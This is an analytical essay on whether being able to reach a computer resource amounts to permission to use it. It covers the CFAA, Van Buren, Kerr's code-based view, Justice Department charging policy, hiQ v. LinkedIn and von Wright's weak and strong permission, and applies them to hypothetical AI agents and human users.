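# Whether an unguarded path implies permission in computer-access law and for AI agents

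## What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids and what it leaves undefined

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as opening files or using websites, to carry out a task for a person or organization, called its principal. Suppose a company gives an agent a login and asks it to summarize last quarter's sales reports. While searching the shared drive, the agent finds a folder of personnel files that its login can open. Nobody has told the agent about the folder or told it to keep out. May the agent treat being able to open the folder as permission to read the files?

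People asked the same question about human users long before agents existed. In the United States, the debate has mostly been about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against computer intrusion. Congress made it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" but did not define the phrase.

### The offense

The Act is section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which covers crimes and criminal procedure. It forbids seven kinds of conduct, from espionage to extortion, but § 1030(a)(2) matters most for an unguarded path. Such a path is a way to a computer resource that no technical control blocks for the person or program using it. A person violates § 1030(a)(2) who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains" financial records, information from federal agencies, or "information from any protected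 computer". A computer is protected if people use it in interstate commerce or communication. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the ban now covers, at a minimum, all information on all computers that connect to the internet.

Congress did define "exceeds authorized access", in subsection (e)(6), as accessing a computer "with authorization" and using that access "to obtain or alter information in the computer" that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". But as Berris (2023), an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, notes in *Cybercrime and the Law*, this definition depends on the phrase "with authorization", which is itself undefined. Both halves of the offense therefore depend on the meaning of "authorization", which Congress left to the courts.

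The other elements do not narrow the offense much. Courts have held that reading data on a screen counts as "obtaining" it, so opening one personnel file would be enough. The access must be intentional, and a 1986 Senate report quoted by Berris excludes "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Prosecutors must show that the person intended to get in without authorization, but not that the person meant to take anything or defraud anyone. That requirement probably gives some protection to a person who honestly mistook an open page for a public one, though how much depends on what authorization is.

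Congress limited § 1030(a)(3), which punishes trespass into government computers, to "nonpublic" ones. Subsection (a)(2) does not include that word, and its text alone does not make clear whether it excludes a page that anyone can open.

A first offense under (a)(2) is ordinarily a misdemeanor, with up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, if the access served some other crime or tort, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. It rises to ten years after an earlier conviction under the Act. An individual can be fined up to $100,000 for the misdemeanor and $250,000 for the felony, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. The Act also punishes attempts and conspiracies. Because of the commercial advantage condition, a business that collects data from a rival's site without authorization can face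 a felony charge even on a first offense.

### The civil suit

Subsection (g) lets anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation sue for compensation and a court order, but the plaintiff must show one of five factors. Four are impaired medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to a government computer used for justice, defense or national security. The fifth, and the one an ordinary business can realistically show, is a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. (Berris also lists damage to ten or more computers, which raises some criminal penalties but is not included in subsection (g).) A plaintiff who relies on the $5,000 factor alone can recover only economic damages. Every plaintiff must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

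The Act defines "loss" as the victim's reasonable costs, such as those of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring data, along with revenue lost because service was interrupted. The U.S. Supreme Court reads this definition as aimed at technological harm, not the misuse of information. A shop that loses customers because a competitor read its price list has probably not suffered a "loss", but the hours its engineers spend working out who got in can count toward the $5,000 threshold.

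According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a plaintiff must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or in excess of it, obtained information from it, and caused the $5,000 loss. The crime has the same elements except the loss. Courts must interpret the statute's words the same way in civil and criminal cases, and according to Berris most published decisions on § 1030 come from civil suits. So a judge deciding whether one company may copy another's web pages is also interpreting a statute under which people can be imprisoned.

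### Why Congress wrote it

Congress had been interested in computer crime since at least the 1970s, so the film *WarGames* (1983) at most hastened the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though many accounts of the law begin with it. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a world war. President Reagan reportedly watched it at Camp David and asked his advisers whether such a thing could happen, and a House report on the 1984 bill mentions it.

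The Act was meant to fill a gap in older law. As the U.S. Supreme Court explains, theft and trespass statutes were poorly suited to computer intrusions because an intruder could do harm without depriving the owner of property in the traditional sense. For example, someone who copies a file leaves the original in place.

The first version of the Act, passed in 1984, was narrow. It covered unauthorized access that obtained national security or financial information, and trespass into government computers. The Justice Department complained that it made prosecutions difficult, and in 1986 Congress rewrote much of it, changing the intent requirements and adding offenses for fraud, damage and trafficking in passwords. Congress also changed the rule for insiders, which had covered people who used their access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". It replaced that wording with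 "exceeds authorized access", removing the mention of purposes, a change that mattered decades later in *Van Buren*.

Later amendments widened (a)(2) from financial records to any information on any protected computer but left the word "authorization" unchanged, which partly explains why it is now hard to apply. In 1984, 8% of American households had a computer, by one Census measure that Berris cites. It was presumably clear enough who was authorized to use a bank's or an agency's own machine. The same word now governs access to websites whose owners have never met their visitors.

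### Three questions that can get different answers

Arguments about unguarded paths often fail to distinguish whether the access was a crime, whether it was a civil wrong, and whether the owner agreed to it. These questions need separate answers. Suppose a stranger guesses a customer's password on a shop's website and reads the customer's order history, and the shop spends $800 checking its logs. The shop did not agree to this, and the stranger has committed a crime under § 1030(a)(2). But the shop cannot sue under the CFAA, because its $800 loss is below the $5,000 minimum and none of the other factors that would allow a suit applies.

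Using a computer in a way its owner forbids does not necessarily violate the CFAA. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, used his own valid login to search a license-plate database for money, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA. A failed CFAA claim also does not rule out other claims. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found Amazon unlikely to win its CFAA claim over a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity, but Cooley notes that the court expressly left contract and tort claims open. All fifty states also have their own computer-misuse statutes, so conduct that does not violate the CFAA may still be a state crime.

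### Weak and strong permission

Whether the owner agreed is ambiguous because "allowed", in ordinary speech, can mean either that nobody has ruled the act out or that somebody has approved it. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright separated these senses in *Norm and Action*, from his 1959–1960 Gifford Lectures at the University of St Andrews. In the chapter *The Analysis of Norms*, he calls an act weakly permitted if the authority has not forbidden it. An act is strongly permitted if the authority has not forbidden it and its rules cover it, which roughly means that the authority considered the act and decided to let people do it. Every strongly permitted act is also weakly permitted, but the reverse does not hold.

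Von Wright argues that nobody can list every possible act in advance, because new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change. A lawgiver has no reason to rule on tobacco, for example, before anyone smokes it. Someone who does an act that no rule covers has broken no rule, but no one has allowed the act either. Von Wright calls such an act weakly permitted, and he does not count weak permission as a norm.

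The same point has a short formal version. For a long time logicians treated permission as the mirror image of obligation:

$$Pa \equiv \neg O \neg a$$

Defining an act *a* as permitted exactly when there is no obligation to refrain from it treats approval and silence as the same. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) distinguishes them by requiring that a strong permission appear in the rules or follow from what they explicitly permit. If *N* is the whole set of rules, weak permission is $N \nvdash O\neg a$ (no prohibition of *a* follows from the rules), and strong permission is $N \vdash Pa$ (a permission to do *a* does follow). The rules can fail to imply a prohibition without implying a permission. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives an example set of rules under which having a cat and not having one are both fine. The rules contain no mention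 of bobcats. If a lease contained those rules, a tenant who brought home a bobcat would break none of them, but would be wrong to claim that the landlord had approved it.

A legal system's silence can amount to approval if the system has a rule permitting whatever it does not forbid. Von Wright's lectures treat this rule as an additional permissive norm that a system may or may not contain, not as part of what permission means. A system can also have the opposite default, forbidding anything done without permission.

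The CFAA punishes people for *lacking* authorization, so at first sight it seems to set that stricter default. If authorization means strong permission, every visitor to a web page needs a grant from somebody, and hardly any visitor has an explicit one. If people are "without authorization" only when a rule or barrier shuts them out, weak permission is enough. Much of the disagreement over the Act is about which reading to take and what can count as a grant or a barrier.

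Permission can be granted without being stated. Von Wright allows that an authority may have strongly permitted an act without knowing it, because the permission follows from other norms it has issued. An owner who sets up a website for the whole world has arguably done something similar. Strong permission also comes in degrees. The lowest is toleration, in which the authority commits only to not interfering. If the authority also forbids others to hinder the act, the holder has what von Wright calls a right, and if it orders others to make the act possible, the holder has a claim. Someone who defends reading an open page usually needs only toleration, and it would be odd to say that the owner must keep the page online.

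Inferring the owner's consent from an unguarded path takes two steps. The first goes from "nothing blocks this" to "nothing forbids this", and it fails whenever there is a rule that no technical control enforces. The second goes from "nothing forbids this" to "someone allowed this". In the opening example, the open folder shows that the login works on it. An administrator may have meant the agent to have the personnel files or may have forgotten they were there, and the agent would see the same open folder in both cases.

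### Five test cases

The main views of authorization can be compared on the following cases. In each, the visitor may be a person or an AI agent.

1. **A public product page.** A shop puts a page on the web with no login. The visitor opens it and reads the price.
2. **The same page after a warning.** The shop has written to this particular visitor and told it to stay away. The page still opens, and the visitor reads it again.
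3. **A changed number.** A customer looks at her own record, at a web address that ends in 1041. She changes the ending to 1042 and sees another customer's record, because the site does not check who is asking.
4. **A login that opens too much.** An organization issues a login for one job. The login also happens to open an internal folder that has nothing to do with the job.
5. **A password in a file.** A principal gives an agent a file to read. The file contains a password to another system, and the password works.

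The product page is technically the same before and after the warning, and the only new fact is what the owner has said. The changed number and the overbroad login both involve a control that is missing or too loose, but the person with the login has at least been granted some kind of access for some purpose. In the password case, the other system has a barrier that works as designed, and the agent gets through by entering the correct password. The principal certainly allowed the agent to read the file, but that permission may not cover using what the file contains, and the principal may not be entitled to permit that use.

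## Van Buren and the view that only a technical gate withholds permission

Several of these cases depend on whether an owner's stated restrictions count when no technical control enforces them. In *Van Buren*, the U.S. Supreme Court came close to answering that question but declined to in a footnote. It did not adopt the code-based view, on which only technical limits make access unauthorized, or hold that people may take whatever they can open. Supporters of the code-based view still call the decision a major victory, and they are mostly right.

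### The license-plate search

The case began in Georgia when Sergeant Van Buren asked a local man named Andrew Albo for a personal loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and complained to the sheriff's office that Van Buren was trying to shake him down. The FBI then set up a test in which Albo would offer Van Buren about $5,000 to search the state's license-plate database, supposedly to find out whether a woman Albo had met at a strip club was an undercover officer. According to the Supreme Court, Van Buren ran the plate from his patrol car under his own login, found the entry the FBI had planted, and told Albo he had information to share.

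Van Buren's training forbade "any personal use" of the database, so he knew he was breaking the rule. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the conviction. In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three, in an opinion by Justice Barrett.

Both sides accepted that Van Buren was authorized to use the database system and could use it to retrieve license-plate records. They disagreed only over whether his motive took away that entitlement.

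### How the majority read the statute

The argument starts from the word "so" in the statute's definition, under which a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information that he "is not entitled so to obtain". Van Buren argued that "so" refers to the method the definition has already described, using a computer that one has authorization to access. On that reading, if a person may get the information through that computer, his reasons for getting it do not matter. The government took "so" to cover the particular circumstances in which he got it, including any limit that someone had "specifically and explicitly" communicated to him. The Court sided with Van Buren because "so" normally refers to something the text has already mentioned, whereas the government's limits could come from anywhere, even a private agreement.

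The government reasonably replied that "so" adds nothing on Van Buren's reading and that Congress could have left it out. The Court answered with the example of an employee who downloads restricted personnel files that he may not obtain by computer, although human resources would have given him paper copies. Without "so", he could argue that he was entitled to the information. The word rules out that defense because only an entitlement to get the information by computer counts.

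The opinion then contrasts two folders. A person who may pull information from Folder Y does not violate the Act by doing so, whatever his purpose. He does violate it by taking information from Folder X, which is "prohibited" and to which he "lacks access". Under the government's reading, liability for taking information from Folder Y would have depended on motive. An employee could lawfully open a file in the morning to prepare for a meeting and commit a crime by opening the same file in the afternoon to write a resume for a competitor.

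The government objected that any ordinary speaker would say Van Buren had exceeded his authorized access. The Court partly conceded this. But Congress had written its own definition of the phrase, and in computing "access" means entering a system or a part of one, such as a file, folder or database. On this reading, a person exceeds authorized access by entering a part of the system for which they have no access privileges, and having an improper purpose for entering a part they are allowed to enter is not a violation.

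Reading access as entry also makes the two halves of § 1030(a)(2) consistent. "Without authorization" covers outside hackers, who have no permission to use the computer at all. "Exceeds authorized access" covers inside hackers, who may use the computer but enter an area closed to them. Both halves then require what the Court called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot access a system, or an area within it. The government wanted the user's purpose to matter under the second half but not the first, and it could not explain why Congress would have intended that difference.

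The definitions of "damage" and "loss" also weighed against the government's reading, since Van Buren's search corrupted no data and harmed no system. So did the "breathtaking" amount of ordinary conduct that it would have made criminal, such as reading the news on a work computer, embellishing a dating profile or using a pseudonym on Facebook. Liability would also have depended heavily on how a policy was worded. Violating a police department's rule against *accessing* its database for personal reasons would have breached the CFAA, while violating a rule against *using the information* for personal reasons would not, although the department might see little difference between the two rules.

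### What the Court left open

The decision leaves open what counts as a gate. In footnote 8, the Court wrote that it need not address whether the inquiry depends only on technological limits or also on limits in contracts or policies. That is odd in a case about a policy. Orin Kerr, the law professor whose brief the footnote cites, admits in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021) that he was puzzled at first. His best guess is that the decision makes the CFAA a trespass statute and leaves lower courts to work out which barriers are real enough for the statute to apply.

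The footnote can also be read to mean that the Court decided that a limit on purpose does not close a gate, but left open whether a flat ban does. The policy governed why Van Buren could search the database, not whether he could enter it. A rule that no sergeant may ever open the database would govern entry, which makes it closer to a gate.

Footnote 9 gives some support to a technical test. It discusses the 1986 ban on trafficking in passwords "through which a computer may be accessed without authorization". Quoting the law professor Patricia Bellia's *A Code-Based Approach to Unauthorized Access* (2016), the Court observed that this ban refers to a specific type of authorization, authentication, which depends on whether a user's credentials get him past the gate. Kerr tends to think that authentication is the right test, but he reads the footnote as suggesting that test without adopting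 it. His reading seems correct, because the Court said only that the gates reading "aligns with" the password ban.

*Van Buren* does not support the inference that a person has permission because the system let him in. The Court held that a person who may obtain information does not lose that permission because his motive is bad. Both sides had agreed that Van Buren was entitled to the plate records, so the Court never had to decide whether that entitlement came from his job, his department's rules or his working login.

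The folder example has the same gap. The Court simply stipulates that Folder X is prohibited *and* that the person lacks access to it. In a real office the two can come apart. A policy might forbid an agent to open the personnel folder although its login works there, or the folder might be open by mistake with no policy about it at all. "Lacks access" suggests that such a folder is like Folder Y, and a policy against opening it suggests that it is like Folder X. The opinion does not settle which of these matters. (Justice Thomas, dissenting, assumed that an employer's flat ban on opening a "games" folder would be enough to close it.)

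### The case for requiring a technical gate

Kerr set out the code-based view in *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003), long before the decision. He argues that an owner can control a computer by code or by contract. Control by code means, for example, giving each user an account with a password and limiting what that account can open. Control by contract means letting people in and relying on them to follow the rules, which for Kerr include terms of service, workplace policies and even unstated conditions. He compares control by code to a locked door, and control by contract to an open door with a sign forbidding strangers to enter.

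Kerr proposes that only circumventing code should count as access without authorization. A user can circumvent code by logging in as someone else, which he calls false identification, or by exploiting a flaw to make a program do something contrary to its intended function. In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker feeds a program more data than it has room for and can gain control of the machine. A login page that accepts any username and password counts for little because, as Kerr points out, it looks like control by code but does not keep anyone out, just as a sign does not.

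The best argument for this view is that if breaking an owner's rule were enough to make access criminal, every computer owner could define crimes. Kerr imagines a website that only right-handed people may visit, and an owner who puts up a public page, announces that nobody may look at it and reports everyone who clicks. In 2008 he posted mock terms of use for the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that barred anyone who had been to Alaska or whose middle name was Ralph. In his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2020), filed in support of Van Buren, he accepts that owners are free to announce such rules but objects to enforcing them with federal criminal law.

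Kerr doesn't think courts could enforce only the sensible rules, because the Act has no standard for deciding which restrictions are important or clear enough. If judges chose which ones to enforce, people would learn what was criminal from court decisions made after they had acted, and judges would be doing Congress's job of deciding what is a crime.

A related argument is about fair notice. Few people read the terms of the sites they use, and many terms are vague, so a typical user cannot know whether he is complying with all of them. A law that made it a crime to break those terms might be unconstitutionally vague. A password prompt gives clearer notice, since someone who has to guess a password can hardly think he has the owner's permission.

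Kerr's brief offers the case of Lori Drew as a real example of this worry. Drew was a Missouri mother involved in a hoax in which a fake MySpace profile befriended a 13-year-old girl and then turned on her. The girl killed herself. State prosecutors declined to bring charges, but federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Drew under the CFAA, on the theory that the fake profile broke MySpace's terms of service and so every use of it was unauthorized access. In 2008 a jury convicted her of three misdemeanors. The judge later threw the case out because reading the Act to cover MySpace's terms would make it void for vagueness. Kerr, who helped defend Drew, notes that the prosecutors' detailed memorandum seeking the maximum sentence of three years in prison did not mention the terms of service. He concludes that if the government can punish breaches of terms, it can prosecute anyone it thinks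 needs prosecuting.

Van Buren also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The Court found no need for it because the text already supported him. But lenity should carry more weight on the question in footnote 8, because neither the word "so" nor the undefined word "authorization" settles whether a policy can be a gate. If the usual tools of interpretation leave that in real doubt, lenity favors the code-based view.

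Bellia reaches the same conclusion as Kerr about both halves of the offense, based on the CFAA's text, purpose and history. She also argues that even if owners of networked computers should have stronger legal protection, the Act's ban on unauthorized access is the wrong way to provide it.

Kerr's argument from the older law of consent is less convincing. Under that law, a man who borrows a car by promising to return it in a few minutes, but keeps it for hours, is not guilty of using it without the owner's consent, because the owner agreed to lend it. A lie invalidates consent only when it concerns the act itself, not a side matter. Kerr likens breaking terms of service to keeping the car too long, and using a stolen password to lying about the act itself. But he treats the computer's response as the owner's consent, which is reasonable only when the owner chose that response. When a folder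 opens because an administrator made a mistake, nobody has agreed to anything, and the analogy assumes the consent that is in dispute. Kerr grants that the analogy does not clearly answer how courts should read the statute.

### The careless owner

The main objection to the code-based view is that it rewards whoever finds a careless owner, as one of Kerr's own examples shows. A hospital runs a wireless network. Jennifer, who has no account, discovers that she can connect with her laptop from outside the entrance, and she browses patient files on the hospital's server. If she had to bypass the network's encryption, she has committed the offense. If the hospital left the network open and unencrypted, Kerr writes, her use "could not be without authorization". The argument from fair notice does little to justify that result, because Jennifer presumably knows that the hospital does not want her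 reading its patients' files.

Kerr replies that contract law and the rest of the criminal law would still restrain misuse under his proposal. For example, a separate offense in § 1030(a)(5) covers someone who deliberately deletes files or knocks a server offline, even if he had authorization to use the computer. An employee who copies his employer's files may have stolen trade secrets. Legislatures can also write narrow laws for sensitive databases, such as one against government employees looking up certain records for reasons unrelated to their work. Kerr also expects his rule to encourage owners to install better technical barriers, because they would get the criminal law's protection only by using the methods most likely to keep intruders out.

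This reply works fairly well for someone like Van Buren, whose department could discipline him and whose conduct Congress could address in a law about police databases. It works much less well for Jennifer, who had no contract with the hospital and damaged nothing. The patient files are probably not trade secrets either. She wronged the patients most, and they had no way to secure the network. Telling an owner to secure his network better is reasonable when he complains about his own data, but it does not help other people whose data he left exposed.

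Supporters of the code-based view should probably concede that it leaves a gap here and argue that a legislature should fill it. Kerr makes a similar argument about insiders in his brief, where he acknowledges that prosecutors have no obvious charge when a government employee misuses a sensitive database that contains no trade secrets, and asks the Court to leave the solution to Congress.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

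When the Court decided *Van Buren*, the Justice Department's policy was that a prosecution based only on a breach of a website's terms "may not be warranted", but this did not reassure the Court. In May 2022 the department adopted firmer rules, set out in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* section of the Justice Manual, its handbook for federal prosecutors. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access unless the computer is divided into separate areas, such as files, folders or user accounts, "through computer code or configuration" rather than merely through contracts, terms of service or employee policies. The person must have been authorized to access some areas but unconditionally prohibited from accessing the one he entered, and he must have known the facts that made his access unauthorized. Prosecutors should also decline to prosecute good-faith security research.

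The Justice Department's position resembles the code-based view but is looser. Code or configuration must divide the computer into areas, but something else can close an area to the defendant. The department makes an exception for contracts and policies that entirely prohibit someone from opening particular files or folders in all circumstances. A folder presumably counts as an area by configuration even if everyone on the network can open it, so an employer's flat ban might be enough to close it. In effect, the department treats such a ban as a possible gate, a question the Court left undecided in footnote 8.

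The department also treats authorization as over once a person has received and understood an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter. A technical barrier need not have worked, since in the department's experience such barriers all too often fail to keep intruders out. But breaking the terms of service of a website open to the general public cannot by itself support a charge of exceeding authorized access.

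The policy was still in the Justice Manual on May 2, 2026, which gave May 2022 as the policy's last update. The press release that announced it is now on the department's archive site, which carries a general warning that its information may be outdated. The policy is only guidance for federal prosecutors. It gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, and it does not restrain a private company that sues under the same statute.

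### Footnote 8 in the lower courts

The lower courts disagreed at first about what *Van Buren* had decided. *The CFAA "Gates-Up-or-Down" Metaphor Is Baffling Courts* (2022), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes its writer's earlier assumption that the Court had adopted the gates test, but by March 2022 at least six federal district courts had not read the opinion that way. The disagreement arose partly because much of the passage about gates describes Van Buren's argument, and the Court then agrees with him without restating the test as its own. Kerr thinks this agreement is enough to make the test the Court's.

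Zhao (2023), in a law review note, argues that the test cannot work until the gates are defined, and proposes that Congress amend the Act to cover both code-based gates and gates that authenticate users. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* is less concerned and expects courts to read the gate metaphor narrowly. It acknowledges, however, that cease-and-desist letters and terms of service might still close a gate. That possibility worries people who advise journalists and academic researchers on their methods.

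The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit applied this view to the workplace in *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, decided in August 2025. An employee who was out sick had asked a colleague to log in to her office computer and send her a spreadsheet of her work passwords. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, this violated the employer's computer-use policies, and the employer sued both women under the CFAA and trade-secret law. The court ruled for the employees, holding that "absent evidence of code-based hacking" current employees do not violate the CFAA by breaking workplace computer-use policies (quoted in Proskauer's *Two Notable Tech Law Decisions That Closed Out the Summer*). It noted that employers have many other claims available. Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) describes the ruling as consistent with decisions in the Fourth and Ninth Circuits. In October 2025 the court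 issued an amended opinion with the same holding and, as Proskauer reports, refused to rehear the case.

*Durenleau* arguably goes further than *Van Buren*. Van Buren used his own login for a forbidden purpose, whereas in *Durenleau* one employee got into another's computer, so the dispute was at least partly about entry. In the Third Circuit, breaking a workplace policy therefore does not by itself make a current employee's access unauthorized. The holding does not cover a stranger who has received a warning letter, a visitor who ignores a website's terms, or a file that someone left open by mistake.

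### The code-based view on the five cases

The public product page has no barrier, so the visitor circumvents nothing and commits no offense. On a strict code-based view, this remains true after the shop warns the visitor, because the shop has added only words and the page still opens. If the shop wants the protection of criminal law, it can put the page behind a login. The Justice Department's policy suggests the opposite conclusion about access after a warning, provided the warning was unambiguous and the visitor received and understood it.

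The customer who changes the number is a harder case, but she probably commits no offense on Kerr's test. She types nobody else's password, and the site has no check for her to defeat, which puts her in much the same position as Jennifer outside the hospital. Someone could argue that she exploits a flaw contrary to the site's intended function, because its designers meant each customer to see only her own record. But Kerr's example of such an exploit makes a program malfunction, and this site only returns the page at the address it receives. The Justice Department, by contrast, gives entering someone else's account on a shared web service as an example of conduct it may prosecute.

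Under this view, using a login that opens too much also does not violate the CFAA. Kerr discusses an employee who spends hours looking through his employer's network and copying files before quitting to start a rival company, and concludes that the employee had authorization throughout. An organization that issues an overbroad login is in the same position as that employer, though it may never have agreed to let anyone read the folder and may still have a claim for breach of contract.

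Of the five cases, only the password in a file is a clear violation under the code-based view. The other system's login is a working gate, and the agent gets through it by false identification, unless someone entitled to share the account meant the agent to use it. The violation is getting past that login, so it does not matter that the principal handed over the file or that the password was easy to find in plain text.

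## hiQ v. LinkedIn and the view that a public website needs no permission

On the code-based view, the test is whether a visitor got past a technical barrier. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has suggested first asking whether people need permission to use that kind of computer at all. Under that approach, the CFAA's ban on access "without authorization" does not apply to a website that is open to everyone, and the owner cannot change that by telling one visitor to stay away.

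The court took this position in a dispute between LinkedIn and a small company called hiQ Labs. But it never made a final ruling on the CFAA question, and hiQ eventually agreed to delete everything it had collected. Even so, people often cite the case as a ruling that scraping, which means using a program to copy data from web pages, is legal.

### What hiQ collected and how LinkedIn responded

hiQ's bots copied names, job titles, work histories and skills from LinkedIn profiles. The company sold employers two products based on this data. Keeper predicted which of their employees other firms were most likely to recruit away, and Skill Mapper summarized the skills of their workforce. As Judge Marsha Berzon explained in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), the case concerned only profiles that members had chosen to show to the general public. The members own what they post, and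 LinkedIn has only a non-exclusive license to use it.

LinkedIn's robots.txt file, which gives instructions to bots, prohibited all bots except those with express permission, such as Google's search engine. LinkedIn also ran systems that blocked about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day. In May 2017 it sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter, threatening action under the CFAA and other laws and announcing technical measures to keep hiQ out.

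By then LinkedIn was developing a product similar to Skill Mapper. About a month before the letter, a LinkedIn marketing director asked colleagues about the policy on blocking "(soon-to-be) competitors" from scraping, and added that she was a fan of "knocking out the competition". The trial judge, Edward Chen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, quoted her emails in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022).

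hiQ sued first. It asked the court to declare that LinkedIn could not use the CFAA against it, and it accused LinkedIn of interfering with its contracts with customers such as eBay and Capital One. In August 2017 Judge Chen granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. LinkedIn had to withdraw its letter, remove the barriers to hiQ's access to public profiles and put up no new ones. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in September 2019. In 2021 the Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the court to reconsider it in light of *Van Buren*. The same three judges upheld the injunction again in April 2022.

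### Three kinds of computer

LinkedIn relied on the CFAA as its defense in the appeal. If every visit after the letter violated federal law, hiQ could hardly complain that LinkedIn had disrupted a business built on those visits. So the court had to consider whether hiQ lacked authorization after receiving the letter.

Berzon distinguishes three kinds of computer system:

1. Systems open to the general public, for which nobody needs permission.
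2. Systems for which people need permission and the user has it.
3. Systems for which people need permission and the user does not have it, either for the whole system or for the part the user entered.

She puts public LinkedIn profiles in the first group. In *Van Buren*'s terms, the gates are up for a user in the second group and down for a user in the third. A public website, which belongs to the first group, has "no gates to lift or lower in the first place".

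She first argues that the word "authorization" suggests someone has specially recognized or admitted a person, so a law against access without authorization presupposes a system that people normally need permission to use. Where everyone can enter by default and the owner shuts out one person, she argues, ordinary speakers would call that a ban, not a lack of authorization. She compares this to a case in which a shopping mall excluded a particular man, but the example does not help her much. A man who goes back into a mall that has banned him may well be trespassing, and it would not be odd to say that he went in without authorization.

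The statute's history supports her better. A 1984 House report compared the offense to "breaking and entering", and the first version covered only computers closed to the public. When Congress extended the ban to any protected computer in 1996, the Senate Judiciary Committee described the aim as more protection for privacy and confidentiality. Opening a page that is available to anyone is hard to describe as breaking in. But there were no public websites in 1984, so Congress's silence about them, like the silence of von Wright's lawgiver about tobacco, is weak evidence that it decided to leave them out.

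LinkedIn pointed out that the word "nonpublic" appears in § 1030(a)(3) but not in (a)(2). Berzon replied that Congress added the word because someone allowed to use an agency's public website might otherwise escape conviction for entering its other computers. That explains why the word is in (a)(3), but it does not show that (a)(2) excludes public pages. She also relied on the rule of lenity, and her conclusion probably depends heavily on it.

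She also relies on the Stored Communications Act, which protects email and similar messages and has nearly the same wording. The Ninth Circuit had already distinguished public from restricted websites under that law. But the House report she quotes on it lists "warnings", along with passwords and encryption, among the signs a person might encounter that a communication is not open to all. A letter sent separately may not count, since the report describes what people encounter while gaining access. A notice on the page itself would seem to count, so an owner could use the same passage against her argument.

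Berzon also worried that if LinkedIn won, companies could decide, for any reason, who may collect data that they do not own and that they show to everyone else, which might create "information monopolies". The concern is more persuasive for LinkedIn, whose members wrote the profiles and wanted people to see them, than for a shop that wrote its own price list. She mentions again in her conclusion on the CFAA that LinkedIn does not own the data, but her reading of "without authorization" does not seem to depend on it.

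### No permission required, and none given

The ruling is more tentative than its reasoning suggests. hiQ would probably have gone out of business without the injunction, and because it had so much more to lose than LinkedIn, it only needed to raise "serious questions" about the merits, which the court held it had done. In places Berzon went further, calling it "likely" that reading publicly available data is not access without authorization, but this was a prediction made at a preliminary stage. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) overstate the decision in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* when they write that the court clarified that logged-out access "could not" be without authorization.

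A trial court applied the reasoning more firmly in *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (June 2022), holding that scraping publicly available data did not violate the CFAA and citing *hiQ*. This account comes from *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say About the Legality of Data Scraping*, by Farella Braun + Martel, a law firm that had represented hiQ.

Even a final ruling on these lines would not have meant that LinkedIn had agreed to hiQ's access. Systems in the first group do not require permission, which is different from the owner having given it. In von Wright's terms, hiQ may have had weak permission under the CFAA, because the statute did not forbid what it was doing, but it had no strong permission from LinkedIn, which had refused it in writing.

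For five years hiQ had more than weak permission, because the injunction forbade LinkedIn to block it. That gave hiQ what von Wright calls a right. But Judge Chen imposed the injunction on LinkedIn after finding that hiQ had raised serious questions about unfair competition, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it based on hiQ's claim about its customer contracts. Public access to the pages would not have been enough to win the injunction.

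Berzon also stressed that companies whose sites are scraped may have other claims, such as copyright infringement, breach of contract, breach of privacy and trespass to chattels, which is wrongful interference with someone's movable property. Courts have disagreed about when scraping a public site is trespass to chattels. In 2000 a federal judge in California stopped the auction aggregator Bidder's Edge from crawling eBay, reasoning that eBay's servers were private property and that eBay gave the public only conditional access to them. According to Pattison and colleagues, the crawler generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held, in a case about mass emails to Intel's employees, that trespass to chattels requires actual or threatened injury to the property. A bot that reads a few pages an hour is therefore unlikely to commit this tort in California,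 even if the site's owner has told it to stay away.

### How the case ended

hiQ won its injunction but did not survive as a business. It lost its funding and its employees, and it wound down its operations in 2018. In August 2022 Judge Chen dissolved the injunction because hiQ no longer had an ongoing business to protect.

That fall Judge Chen ruled on LinkedIn's claim for breach of contract. hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's User Agreement, which forbade scraping, when it bought advertising and subscriptions. hiQ argued that the agreement was ambiguous because LinkedIn also told members in it that others could "see, copy and use" what they shared. Chen disagreed. Warning members that outsiders may collect their data, he wrote, is "not a blessing for third parties to do so through expressly prohibited means". LinkedIn's acknowledgment that people could copy a profile did not show that it had approved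 of hiQ's way of copying it.

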